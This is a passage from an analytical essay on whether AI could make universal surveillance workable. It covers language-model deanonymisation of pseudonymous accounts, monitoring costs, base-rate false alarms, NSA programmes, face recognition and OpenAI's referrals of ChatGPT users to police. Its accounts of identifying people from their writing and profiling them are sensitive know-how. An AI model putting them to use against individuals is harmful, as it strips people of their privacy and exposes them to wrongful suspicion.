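These people were probably easier to find than most, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying very hard to hide and may have written more freely as a result. People are also much easier to identify when they write more. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' activity between different film communities and tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned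 ten or more.

The researchers also estimate that if only one in 10,000 of the people they searched for were in the pool, the system would find about 9 per cent of those who were, at 90 per cent precision. This would be the paper's most important result for anyone hoping to find rare plotters, but it is also the weakest. To be that precise when matches are that rare, the system could make only about one false match per million searches. The researchers tried 5,000 searches for people who weren't in the pool, far too few to measure such a low rate. The 45 per cent figure is much better supported, but it comes from an experiment in which every person had an account to find.

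AI may also be able to identify people by their writing style. The system built by Lermen and colleagues relied mostly on what people wrote about, but a reader commenting on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions that the journalist Kelsey Piper found Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably recognise her unpublished writing. Piper has published a great deal, so her result is weak evidence that the model could recognise the writing of someone who hasn't.

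### What can AI infer once it knows who someone is?

Language models are good at working out facts that people never state directly. Lermen and colleagues describe AutoProfiler, a system in which four AI agents extract personal attributes from a person's pseudonymous posts. Its developers reported 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. Other researchers have inferred people's location, occupation and income from their comments.

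Inferences from appearance are more contentious. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a neural network to guess sexual orientation from dating photographs. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for human judges. Critics replied that the network mostly detected styling choices, such as hair and glasses. The test also used equal numbers of gay and straight faces, which made it much easier than judging people in the street.

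These are all facts about what someone is like, but a monitoring system would need to know what they are doing and why, which is harder to test. Researchers can check a guess about a person's job against LinkedIn, but there is no comparable record of secret weapons projects, and too few have existed for anyone to make one easily. A language model could pick out an open threat in a transcript, or notice that someone's purchases do not fit their stated hobby. But we can't infer how often it would be right about a real plot from how accurately it guesses occupations.

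### What are police and intelligence agencies known to do?

Police forces use face recognition routinely. The New York police ran about 26,000 searches, with gaps in oversight, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it has an interest in the subject. Its *Police Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a counterterrorism operation in which Interpol, the international police organisation, ran more than 100,000 images through Interpol's software. The software discarded 94 per cent of them, and investigators reviewed the remaining 6,362. Interpol says the investigators identified 126 suspected terrorists from these.

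The Interpol operation shows fairly clearly what AI contributes. AI reduced 100,000 images to about 6,000, which turned an impractical job into a large but manageable one. But we can't tell from the count of 126 suspects how many others were among the discarded images, or how many of the 126 were really terrorists. Interpol was also searching images it had already collected for a counterterrorism purpose, whereas universal monitoring would start with everybody.

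Human review does not always correct facial recognition software's mistakes. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as enough to arrest someone, when they should have investigated further.

Much less is public about intelligence agencies' methods. Ball interviewed former intelligence agents from several countries, police staff, and people inside large AI companies, and concluded that the extent of surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. His essay opens with a hypothetical in which federal agents use hundreds of AI-run fake accounts to infiltrate protest groups, then preload the members' faces into recognition systems. The separate tools exist, but the scenario is not evidence that an agency has combined them.

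The same caution applies to the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic angered the department by refusing to give up its rule against using its models for bulk domestic surveillance. That is a good reason to think the department wanted to keep the option open, but it does not show that the department was already using AI to watch Americans in bulk. Because of secrecy, though, the lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance.

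### What would it cost to watch everyone?

The cheapest form of monitoring would be to read what people say. A common estimate is that a person speaks 16,000 words a day. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a person's speech comes to about 21,000 tokens a day, or 7.8 million a year. At the end of 2025, they charged around $0.10 to read a million tokens with a small model and around $5 with a leading one. At those prices, reading a year of speech would cost between $0.78 and $39 for one person, and between about $6 billion and $310 billion for all 8 billion people.

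This estimate excludes the cost of microphones, storage, the model's written output and transcription. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day at 150 words a minute talks for about 650 hours a year, so even at ten cents an hour, transcription would cost $65 a year, more than having the model read the text.

Reading each day's speech only once would also miss most of what makes a plot recognisable. A question about fertiliser on Monday might be suspicious only because of a remark made three weeks earlier. If the model reread the previous month's speech every day, reading would cost thirty times as much. Short summaries would be cheaper, but writing them would require knowing in advance which remarks would matter.

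Video costs more because it contains far more data. The table is based on the assumptions that one camera runs for 16 waking hours a day and that a model uses 250 tokens per still frame.

| What the model reads for one person | Tokens a year | Cost at $0.10 per million | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's speech, once | 7.8 million | $0.78 | $39 |
| The past month's speech, every day | 234 million | $23 | $1,170 |
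| One video frame a minute | 88 million | $9 | $438 |
| One video frame a second | 5.3 billion | $526 | $26,280 |

Bostrom estimated that his whole system would cost about $140 per person per year. Processing a person's speech with a small model would cost well under that. Processing one frame of video per second would cost more, even at the lowest price, and the freedom tag has several cameras. One frame per minute would be affordable, but the system could miss what a person does between frames.

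Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so the video figures may be very different in a few years. A monitoring agency could also run its own models for less than the list price. Another way to save money would be to have a simple program in the tag discard uneventful footage, but the better model would then never examine anything the program discarded by mistake.

Recognising people in video also takes a lot of computing power. FarSight needed eight high-end graphics processors to handle 7 frames a second of ordinary high-definition video, so it would need about 34 to process every frame from a single camera recording at 30 frames a second. Most uses wouldn't need every frame, and FarSight does unusually heavy work, including correcting for the distortion hot air causes over long distances. Even so, estimates for reading text are a poor guide to the computing power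 needed to analyse video.

Bostrom's claim that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output depends on how one measures output. In 2019, when his paper appeared, spending $140 on each of the world's 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. By 2025 output had grown to about $117 trillion by the first measure and $207 trillion by the second. The same $140 for each of 8 billion people would be just under 1 per cent of the first total and a little over half a per cent of the second.

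The market-rate figure is better for chips and sensors, which countries buy at world prices. The other measure is better for staff, who would be cheaper to hire in poorer countries. On either measure, the world could afford $140 a head. A country that produces $1,000 per person could not easily afford it, because the system would take 14 per cent of its output. Since universal monitoring has to include every country, richer countries would have to pay for poorer ones.

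### What remains hard to observe?

Intention is the hardest thing to observe directly. AI can analyze what people say and write about their plans, but someone working alone doesn't have to tell anyone. Physical signs are a poor substitute, because a person whose racing pulse is picked up by a camera could be planning a murder, late for a train or nervous about being filmed. People also change their minds, so even a correct reading of someone's intention may be wrong a few days later.

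Work done away from computers leaves much less for AI to read. The experiments on pseudonymous accounts succeeded because the account holders had written a lot, and AI correctly identified very few of the film fans who had left only one clue. A person who already knows how to do something, and has the materials at home, might leave almost no record before the final act. Cameras in every room would record more of this work, but they are the most expensive and most intrusive part of Bostrom's design.

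Even complete footage may not show the purpose of an act, since dangerous laboratory work can look like legitimate research. An expert in the room might still need to ask what the sample was, where it came from and who had ordered the work. AI could find some of those answers in invoices and laboratory notebooks, if nobody has falsified the records. Somebody would have to test the sample to get the rest.

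## Can a few plotters be found among millions of innocent people?

A monitoring system has to turn its records into decisions about whom to investigate, and some will be wrong. When plotters are very rare, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. Computer scientists raised this objection to the data-mining plans the US government considered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out less than people often assume.

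### The base-rate arithmetic

The base rate is the share of the watched population that really is plotting. Bayes' rule combines it with the accuracy of a test to give the test's precision, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter. In words, precision is the share of the population that is both plotting and flagged, divided by the share that is flagged for any reason. If P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, the rule is:

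P(plotter | flag) = P(flag | plotter) × P(plotter) ÷ [P(flag | plotter) × P(plotter) + P(flag | innocent) × P(innocent)]

Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, a base rate of one in a million. A test catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It will flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter.

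The test still narrows the search a lot. The odds against any given person being a plotter were a million to one before the test, and are about 1,000 to one for a person it flags. Arresting everyone on the list would be a disaster, but a large country could afford to have an investigator spend one working day on each person, which would take about 1,400 investigators a year.

But that assumes the system judges each person only once. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, warned Congress that monthly screening with 99.9 per cent accuracy could wrongly flag as many as 3 million Americans a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, object that this estimate assumes almost all of each month's mistakes are new. A test that misjudges someone in March will probably misjudge the same person in April, so they think the figure could be up to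 ten times too high. However, a system that judged everyone daily with the same accuracy and made new mistakes each time would raise about 110 million false alarms a year. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless we know how often the system judges people.

### When does a second test help?

The obvious remedy is to screen in stages, with each test given only to people the previous one flagged. If a second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 294 of the 297 plotters but only 300 of the 300,000 innocent people, so nearly half of those still flagged will be plotters. A third such test would leave about 291 plotters and probably no innocent people.

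Each stage also loses some plotters. The number missed rises from 3 to 6 to 9, which matters most for a single-release pathogen.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. It requires that an innocent person who fails the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. But a vaccine researcher's work may make both their purchases and their search history look alarming. If both tests wrongly flag the same people, the second removes none of them from the list.

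Even a small overlap between the two tests' errors accounts for most of the innocent people flagged by both. In the table, some of the innocent people flagged by the first test are certain to be flagged by the second, and the rest have the usual 0.1 per cent chance.

| Share of false alarms certain to fool the second test | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | about 50% |
| 1% | 3,300 | 8% |
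| 10% | 30,300 | 1% |
| All | 300,000 | 0.1% |

The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. Running a second AI model on the same purchase records might add very little, but a visit to the laboratory could settle the matter.

Jensen and colleagues simulated a second test that used people's contacts. They created 1,000 groups of five people and made 2 per cent of the groups terrorist cells. Each person had four links to others, about half of them inside the group. The first test scored people individually, and the second averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. The second test was better than the first at every threshold, because an innocent person with an alarming score usually had contacts with ordinary scores, which lowered the average.

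In another version, the simulated system looked up contacts only for the 2 per cent of people with the highest scores, and then for the people linked to them. Accuracy fell but remained moderately high, and the system needed full records on only about 10 per cent of the population. This suggests that a system could screen everyone without collecting full records on everyone.

However, the method gives almost no help against someone working alone. Friends may also share the harmless trait that caused the first false alarm, so their scores could seem to confirm it. The simulation also covered only 5,000 people and used a base rate 20,000 times higher than one in a million, so it cannot show whether false alarms would become rare enough for a population of 300 million.

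### Is terrorism too rare to learn from?

So far the 99 per cent test has been an assumption. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argue that nobody can build such a test. Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They object to predictive data mining, which searches everyone's records for statistical signs of a plot, but accept that software can help investigators trace links from a known suspect.

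Credit card companies can find fraud this way because they have many thousands of known examples each year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently, so Jonas and Harper see no pattern for software to learn. An agency could search for unusual behaviour instead, but everybody is unusual in some way, and a plotter can try to act normally. Even marketers, who can learn from millions of past customers, mostly target people who don't buy anything.

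Jonas and Harper's main example is a search by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. Soon after the 2001 attacks, Asher searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered most threatening, and five of them were hijackers. They treat this as a failure because more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks.

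The result is more ambiguous than they suggest. There were 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million people, so someone on the list was more than 60,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as someone chosen at random. Police could have looked into all 1,200. But the list missed 14 of the 19, and hindsight had shaped the search. We can't tell from this how well Asher would have done in August 2001, or against plotters of another background.

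The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar conclusion to Jonas and Harper. The Council, which advises the US government on science, judged automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable". Software developers rarely know which people in a database are terrorists, so they have little data for training or checking a system. Much of the useful evidence was in free text, video and sound, and linking records from different databases introduced further errors.

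But the National Research Council saw a use for searching for specified patterns, provided that people made the decisions. Searching for patterns seen in earlier plots could force terrorists to try unproven methods. Analysts could also work out what an attack would require even if nobody had attempted it, because some targets leave an attacker few options.

This second possibility weakens the argument from rarity. Someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence has to obtain certain materials and complete certain steps, which biologists know without having studied any bioterrorists. Such knowledge would help much less with "easy nukes", where the materials are in every home.

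### What could capable AI change?

The data-mining specialist Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) replied in *Can Total Information Awareness work* that suspicious patterns would stand out from the noise with enough history and repetition. That was mostly a hope then. Modern AI makes the reply much stronger because it can investigate suspicious patterns as well as flag them.

Older data-mining systems typically scored each person from a table of facts. A language model can read the messages, invoices and laboratory notes behind a score and look for an innocent explanation. An order for an unusual chemical might make sense once the model has read the buyer's emails about a pottery class. This at least reduces the Council's problem with free text.

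Such checks could be cheap. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 for each of their agent's web searches. Even at ten times that price, investigating all 300,000 flags would cost $12 million.

Cheap checks would also let the agency make its first test much less strict, so that it missed fewer plotters. If the first test flagged 10 per cent of the population, investigating those 30 million people at $40 each would cost $1.2 billion, which is within a large country's security budget. The AI would then have to clear all but one in 100,000 of the innocent people to leave only 300 false alarms. Nobody has shown that a model can do this on real people. Software would also have read the private papers of 30 million people, nearly all of them innocent.

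Capable AI can also reason about a plan that nobody has tried before. Given several purchases that are unremarkable individually, it could look for a project that would require them all. It could connect a rented workshop, a delivery to a relative's address and a remark in a message, even if no past plot had combined them. This ability is the best answer to Jonas and Harper because it relies on knowledge of chemistry, biology and human behaviour rather than many earlier attacks.

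But a large population also produces many strange coincidences. If one innocent person in a million has a particular suspicious combination of circumstances, 300 innocent people in the country will have it, as many as there are plotters. A model asked whether someone's purchases fit a weapons project may also produce a convincing story about someone harmless.

### What did bulk phone records achieve?

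The best-documented attempt to use a whole population's data against terrorism is the NSA's collection of American phone records. It began in late 2001, and from 2006 the agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law that expanded US surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. The NSA collected nearly all call records from certain phone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts could begin a search only from a number they had reason to associate with terrorism, and could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step beyond.

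The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent US government body, reviewed the programme with access to classified material. Intelligence agencies had credited Section 215 and another programme with 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Board examined whether investigators could have obtained the same results in those 12 cases in a narrower way.

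It found no case in which the records had directly helped discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In five cases, they helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In the other seven, they added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, usually ones the FBI had obtained independently. The programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect only once in seven years. He was Basaaly Moalin, the al-Shabab donor whose case the NSA had cited to Congress, and the FBI had previously investigated him and closed the case.

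Government officials also argued that the programme might have prevented the 2001 attacks by revealing that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, was calling a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected this argument because the NSA already had the house's number and the government could have asked phone companies for its call records. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI. According to Jonas and Harper, his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book.

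The Board acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative, so a programme can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. But its finding of "minimal value" is hard to dismiss, because it had seen the secret evidence and looked for several kinds of benefit. Schneier and Cohn (2026) write in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that the national security agencies have never published a full analysis of the costs and benefits of mass surveillance. Both are longstanding critics of such surveillance, but the Board's difficulty in finding successes fits their complaint.

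The programme was a poor test of automated detection, though, because the NSA stored everyone's records but its analysts searched them outwards from existing suspects. The results are strong evidence that keeping a nation's call records added little to ordinary investigation. They are much weaker evidence about how useful an AI would be if it could analyse what people said on the calls and look for unknown plotters.

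### Why did targeted surveillance do better?

The NSA's other programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collects the content of calls and internet messages. It targets particular foreigners outside the United States whom the agency expects to communicate useful intelligence. It can also collect the messages of Americans who write to them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed this programme later in 2014 and found it much more useful. The programme provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and supported an existing investigation in about 20 more. By a rough count, there were well over 100 arrests.

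In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring the email account of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. It intercepted messages from an unknown person in the United States who urgently wanted advice about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway with several others, and followed him from Colorado to New York. The plotters gave up when they learned that the police were watching. The bulk phone records produced one extra phone number, which belonged to a man the FBI already knew about.

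Bayes' rule explains much of the difference. Suppose one in 100 of a known terrorist's contacts is involved in a plot. The test that was right about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged in the general population would be right about 91 per cent of the people it flagged among these contacts. Section 702 also collected the content of messages, so some of its advantage came from better evidence.

The Board's figures have limits. Most of the cases came from a list compiled by the intelligence agencies, and the Board said that traditional warrants might have worked in some of them. A count of successes also can't be used to calculate precision, because it omits the targets whose messages led nowhere. The approach also depends on plotters having contact with someone already under suspicion, and a person working alone with household materials may have no such contact.

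### What do 225 terrorism cases show?

Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the New America Foundation, a policy institute, examined the cases of 225 people whom the United States had linked to al-Qaeda or similar groups and tried to establish what had started each investigation. They used court records and news coverage, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little* (2014) explains.

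The bulk phone records played an identifiable part in at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four. PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims* puts the share at 7.5 per cent for all NSA surveillance and 59.6 per cent for traditional methods such as informants, community tips and targeted intelligence. About a third of the cases fall into neither group.

A critique in Lawfare, a national security publication, called the study "fatally flawed". The study's sources are a serious limitation. If secret surveillance produced the first lead and the police then built a case with an informant, the court file might mention only the informant. A plot that intelligence agencies disrupted abroad might never reach an American court. The true share for NSA surveillance could therefore be well above 7.5 per cent.

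The result for bulk phone records is more reliable because the Oversight Board, which could see classified files, reached much the same conclusion. In their summary of the study, *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Cahall, Bergen and Schneider also note that officials already had information about important figures in several plots. One of these figures was David Headley, who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. More data would not necessarily have helped agencies that were failing to use what they had.

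Neither review could count people who decided against a plot because they feared surveillance. A plot that nobody begins leaves no court file, so these people can't be distinguished from those who never considered one.

### What have cameras achieved?

Deterrence is easier to measure for ordinary crime, which is common enough to compare between places. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a systematic review by Eric Piza and colleagues, combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras relative to similar places without them. The fall was largest in car parks, and violent crime did not change significantly. An earlier review by two of the same researchers, Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, found a fall of 16 per cent, mostly in car parks.

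These comparisons include the effect of crimes that cameras deterred, which a list of arrests would miss. But few evaluations assigned cameras at random, and some places introduced better lighting or more patrols at the same time. Car thieves who are deterred by cameras are also a poor model for people willing to die in an attack.

With live face recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past, and software alerts officers if a face seems to match one on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025. By then the force had made more than 1,400 arrests with the technology, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces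 over the year and gave 10 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives more recent figures of 12 false alerts in a year and more than 2,100 arrests in total.

If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at least 99 per cent of alerts were correct. The software is clearly good, but the number of wanted people passing the cameras also helped a great deal. Police made about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned. If only one passer-by in a million had been on the watchlist, the same cameras would have scanned about 3 wanted people and still given 10 false alerts, so at most about a quarter of the alerts would have been correct.

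Something like this seems to have happened to the British Transport Police. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the force scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. That false alert rate is almost exactly the Metropolitan Police's, though Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the figures "laughable". The station cameras found nobody on the watchlist, either because few such people walked past or because the software missed them. By contrast, Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and said all 61 alerts were correct. At the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate, Sussex would have expected less than one false alert.

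Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved black people. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if the errors had fallen at random on passers-by, the chance of eight or more would have been less than about 5 per cent unless roughly half of the passers-by were black. About 14 per cent of Londoners are black. The figures are not very reassuring, although the choice of neighbourhoods and the make-up of the watchlists could explain some of the difference.

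It is also hard to tell how much crime the technology prevents. During a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, police made 170 arrests, and crime fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. That comparison cannot separate the cameras' effect from everything else that changed in Croydon, and the arrest figure leaves out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

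### Which findings carry over to current AI?

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any system, however intelligent. Better AI can lower the error rates, but false alarms will still outnumber plotters unless the false-alarm rate is about as low as the base rate. Starting from a known suspect therefore helps an AI system too. The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that scan their users' conversations for signs of violence.

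The scarcity of past attacks was a good argument against software that needed thousands of examples to learn from, but it is weaker against a model that can work out what a weapon would require. The disappointing record of bulk phone data is also limited evidence about systems that read content. However, supporters of universal monitoring have no comparable programme that succeeded. Face recognition is not comparable, because the police already have a photograph of each person they want and have nothing similar to match against an unknown plot.

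Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, argues that counterterrorism already depends on prediction, and that well-regulated AI could make it more proportionate and less discriminatory. In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that software can have a published accuracy rate, while nobody knows how often a particular police officer's suspicions are right. An agency could measure its software's false alarm rate by running it on people chosen at random, nearly all of whom would be innocent. If it raised no false alarms in about 300,000 cases, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

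Misses are much harder to measure. To show with the same confidence that a system catches 99 per cent of plots, testers would need to try it on about 300 plots without a miss. Stopping the single-release pathogen could require a success rate of 99.9987 per cent, which would take about 230,000 plots to demonstrate. There have been far fewer real attempts at mass destruction, so the tests would have to use invented ones. The National Research Council recommended synthetic data for research of this kind, but warned that it cannot replace validation against real cases. AI could write 230,000 imaginary plots fairly cheaply, but catching them all would be little evidence that the system could catch a plot unlike any of them.

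## What has happened when AI companies watched their users?

OpenAI already uses AI to scan private conversations on ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, for signs of planned violence. When its staff conclude that someone is about to hurt another person, they tell the police. This is the closest working example of what supporters of universal monitoring propose, and it involves real people rather than invented plots.

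OpenAI has an easier job than the operators of Bostrom's panopticon would have. It already holds its users' conversations as text, and some users state their intentions outright. But it has no cameras, so it can't check whether a user who claims to have bought a rifle really has one.

### How does a conversation reach the police?

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process. Software first scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers that sort text into categories, language models that reason about the content, and tools that compare files with known illegal ones. When the software flags an account or conversation, a trained person reviews it, along with the surrounding messages and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour.

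The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. For a serious violation, OpenAI bans the user, closes any other accounts it can link to them and tries to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the danger against fixed criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

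So OpenAI can ban someone for violent conversations without telling anyone else, and it says that most of its enforcement ends there.

The software also finds only what the company has decided to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations its chatbot was having.

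OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that builds up over several conversations. It reports that in its own tests, safe responses in cases involving harm to others improved by 52 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Those tests measure how well the chatbot replies to a dangerous user, not whether a reviewer learns about that user. Futurism complained in *Too Little, Too Late* that the April post gave little detail about the monitoring system. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI did not say how often its software is wrong or how many people review its flags.

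### What happened at Tumbler Ridge?

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account and reviewers read the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

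In February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The suspect, by then 18, was the user OpenAI had banned.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back had failed to catch the shooter's second account, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary does not say when the shooter opened that account or what they wrote there.

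The two accounts involved different failures. The software and the review process worked as they should have on the first account, but managers decided not to take the case further, so more accurate software would have made no difference. With the second, OpenAI failed to detect that someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban was using its product again.

The ban may also have made matters worse. It closed the one account that OpenAI knew to watch, and because the company had not told the police, nobody took over the monitoring. A ban is a sensible way to stop a chatbot from helping an attacker, but it does very little to stop the attack unless the attacker needed the chatbot.

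Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved the eight victims. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so there was time to act. The police could also have connected a referral to an earlier incident. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that local officers had been to the family's home after the suspect started a fire while on drugs. The suspect had also apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. Each of these could have had an innocent explanation, but they look much worse together. They were spread among three technology companies and a police force, similar to how the CIA and FBI held different facts about the hijackers in 2001.

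### What did OpenAI change?

Under the old rule, reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack without having discussed the target, means and timing with a chatbot. The company still requires an imminent and credible risk, but can now infer one from less evidence. She says under the new rule OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

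Calling that danger imminent is odd, since the attack came eight months later. If OpenAI would refer the same account now, it must be using "imminent" much more broadly than it did then.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI began revising its criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so at least some of the work came before the shooting. If the looser rule already applied by then, a second look at the accounts the company had recently banned for violence might have turned this one up. She doesn't mention any such review. It would have taken little work, because the company had already found the accounts and read the conversations.

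It is also easy to write a rule that catches a particular case after its outcome is known. Whether the new threshold is a good one depends on how many other accounts looked like this one in June 2025. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have referred them all, but if there were 5,000, the same rule would have sent police after thousands of people who never hurt anyone.

OpenAI's other promises in the letter included a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive its software is. Victims' families have still filed seven lawsuits over the company's failure to alert the authorities, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*.

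### What happened when OpenAI did tell the police?

The process worked much better in a Florida case that the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in August in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. In March, a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was going to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she went. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre and, if she rejected him, to shoot her and then himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

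OpenAI's system picked up the conversations, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. The FBI passed the information to investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He later pleaded guilty, and a court gave him eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for the first two. His lawyer said he had never owned any guns.

The referral may well have saved the woman's life. Even without a gun, a man who tracks a woman's movements and talks about killing her is dangerous, and his guilty plea makes a misunderstanding unlikely. But he had given a target, a means and a date, so OpenAI could have referred him under its old rule. The case shows that the company can act on a nearly complete confession, but it isn't evidence about the looser rule, which exists for people who reveal less.

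A Brazilian case is harder to judge. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer. The authorities accused him of telling ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI notified the FBI, which notified Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

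His lawyer says he is innocent and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a lot, because a violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just asked for the next scene of a story, or if it had been encouraging a confused man for weeks. If the farmer is guilty, the referral may have protected a child, but otherwise an innocent man spent nearly two months in jail and lost contact with his son because of it.

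### What can a count of referrals show?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

OpenAI had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Two hundred a quarter is 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times as many. The looser threshold probably explains much of the rise. But the company may also have gained users or improved its software, and more people may have been confiding violent thoughts to chatbots, so we can't tell from the count how much the new threshold contributed.

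According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter, and 28 emergency requests. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may cover several people, but OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about violent users more often than governments request the content of users' conversations.

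Over the same six months, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, around 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. Software can compare an image with a library of known illegal images, and possessing one is already a crime. No similar library exists for identifying which conversations will lead to murder.

As Rijo notes, OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users they came from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI also did not say how many accounts it banned. Without such figures, 200 referrals could mean 180 real plots and 20 mistakes, or the reverse. Even arrest figures wouldn't show for certain which referrals were right, because police sometimes arrest innocent people, and a police visit that ends without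 an arrest may still have dissuaded someone from carrying out a plot.

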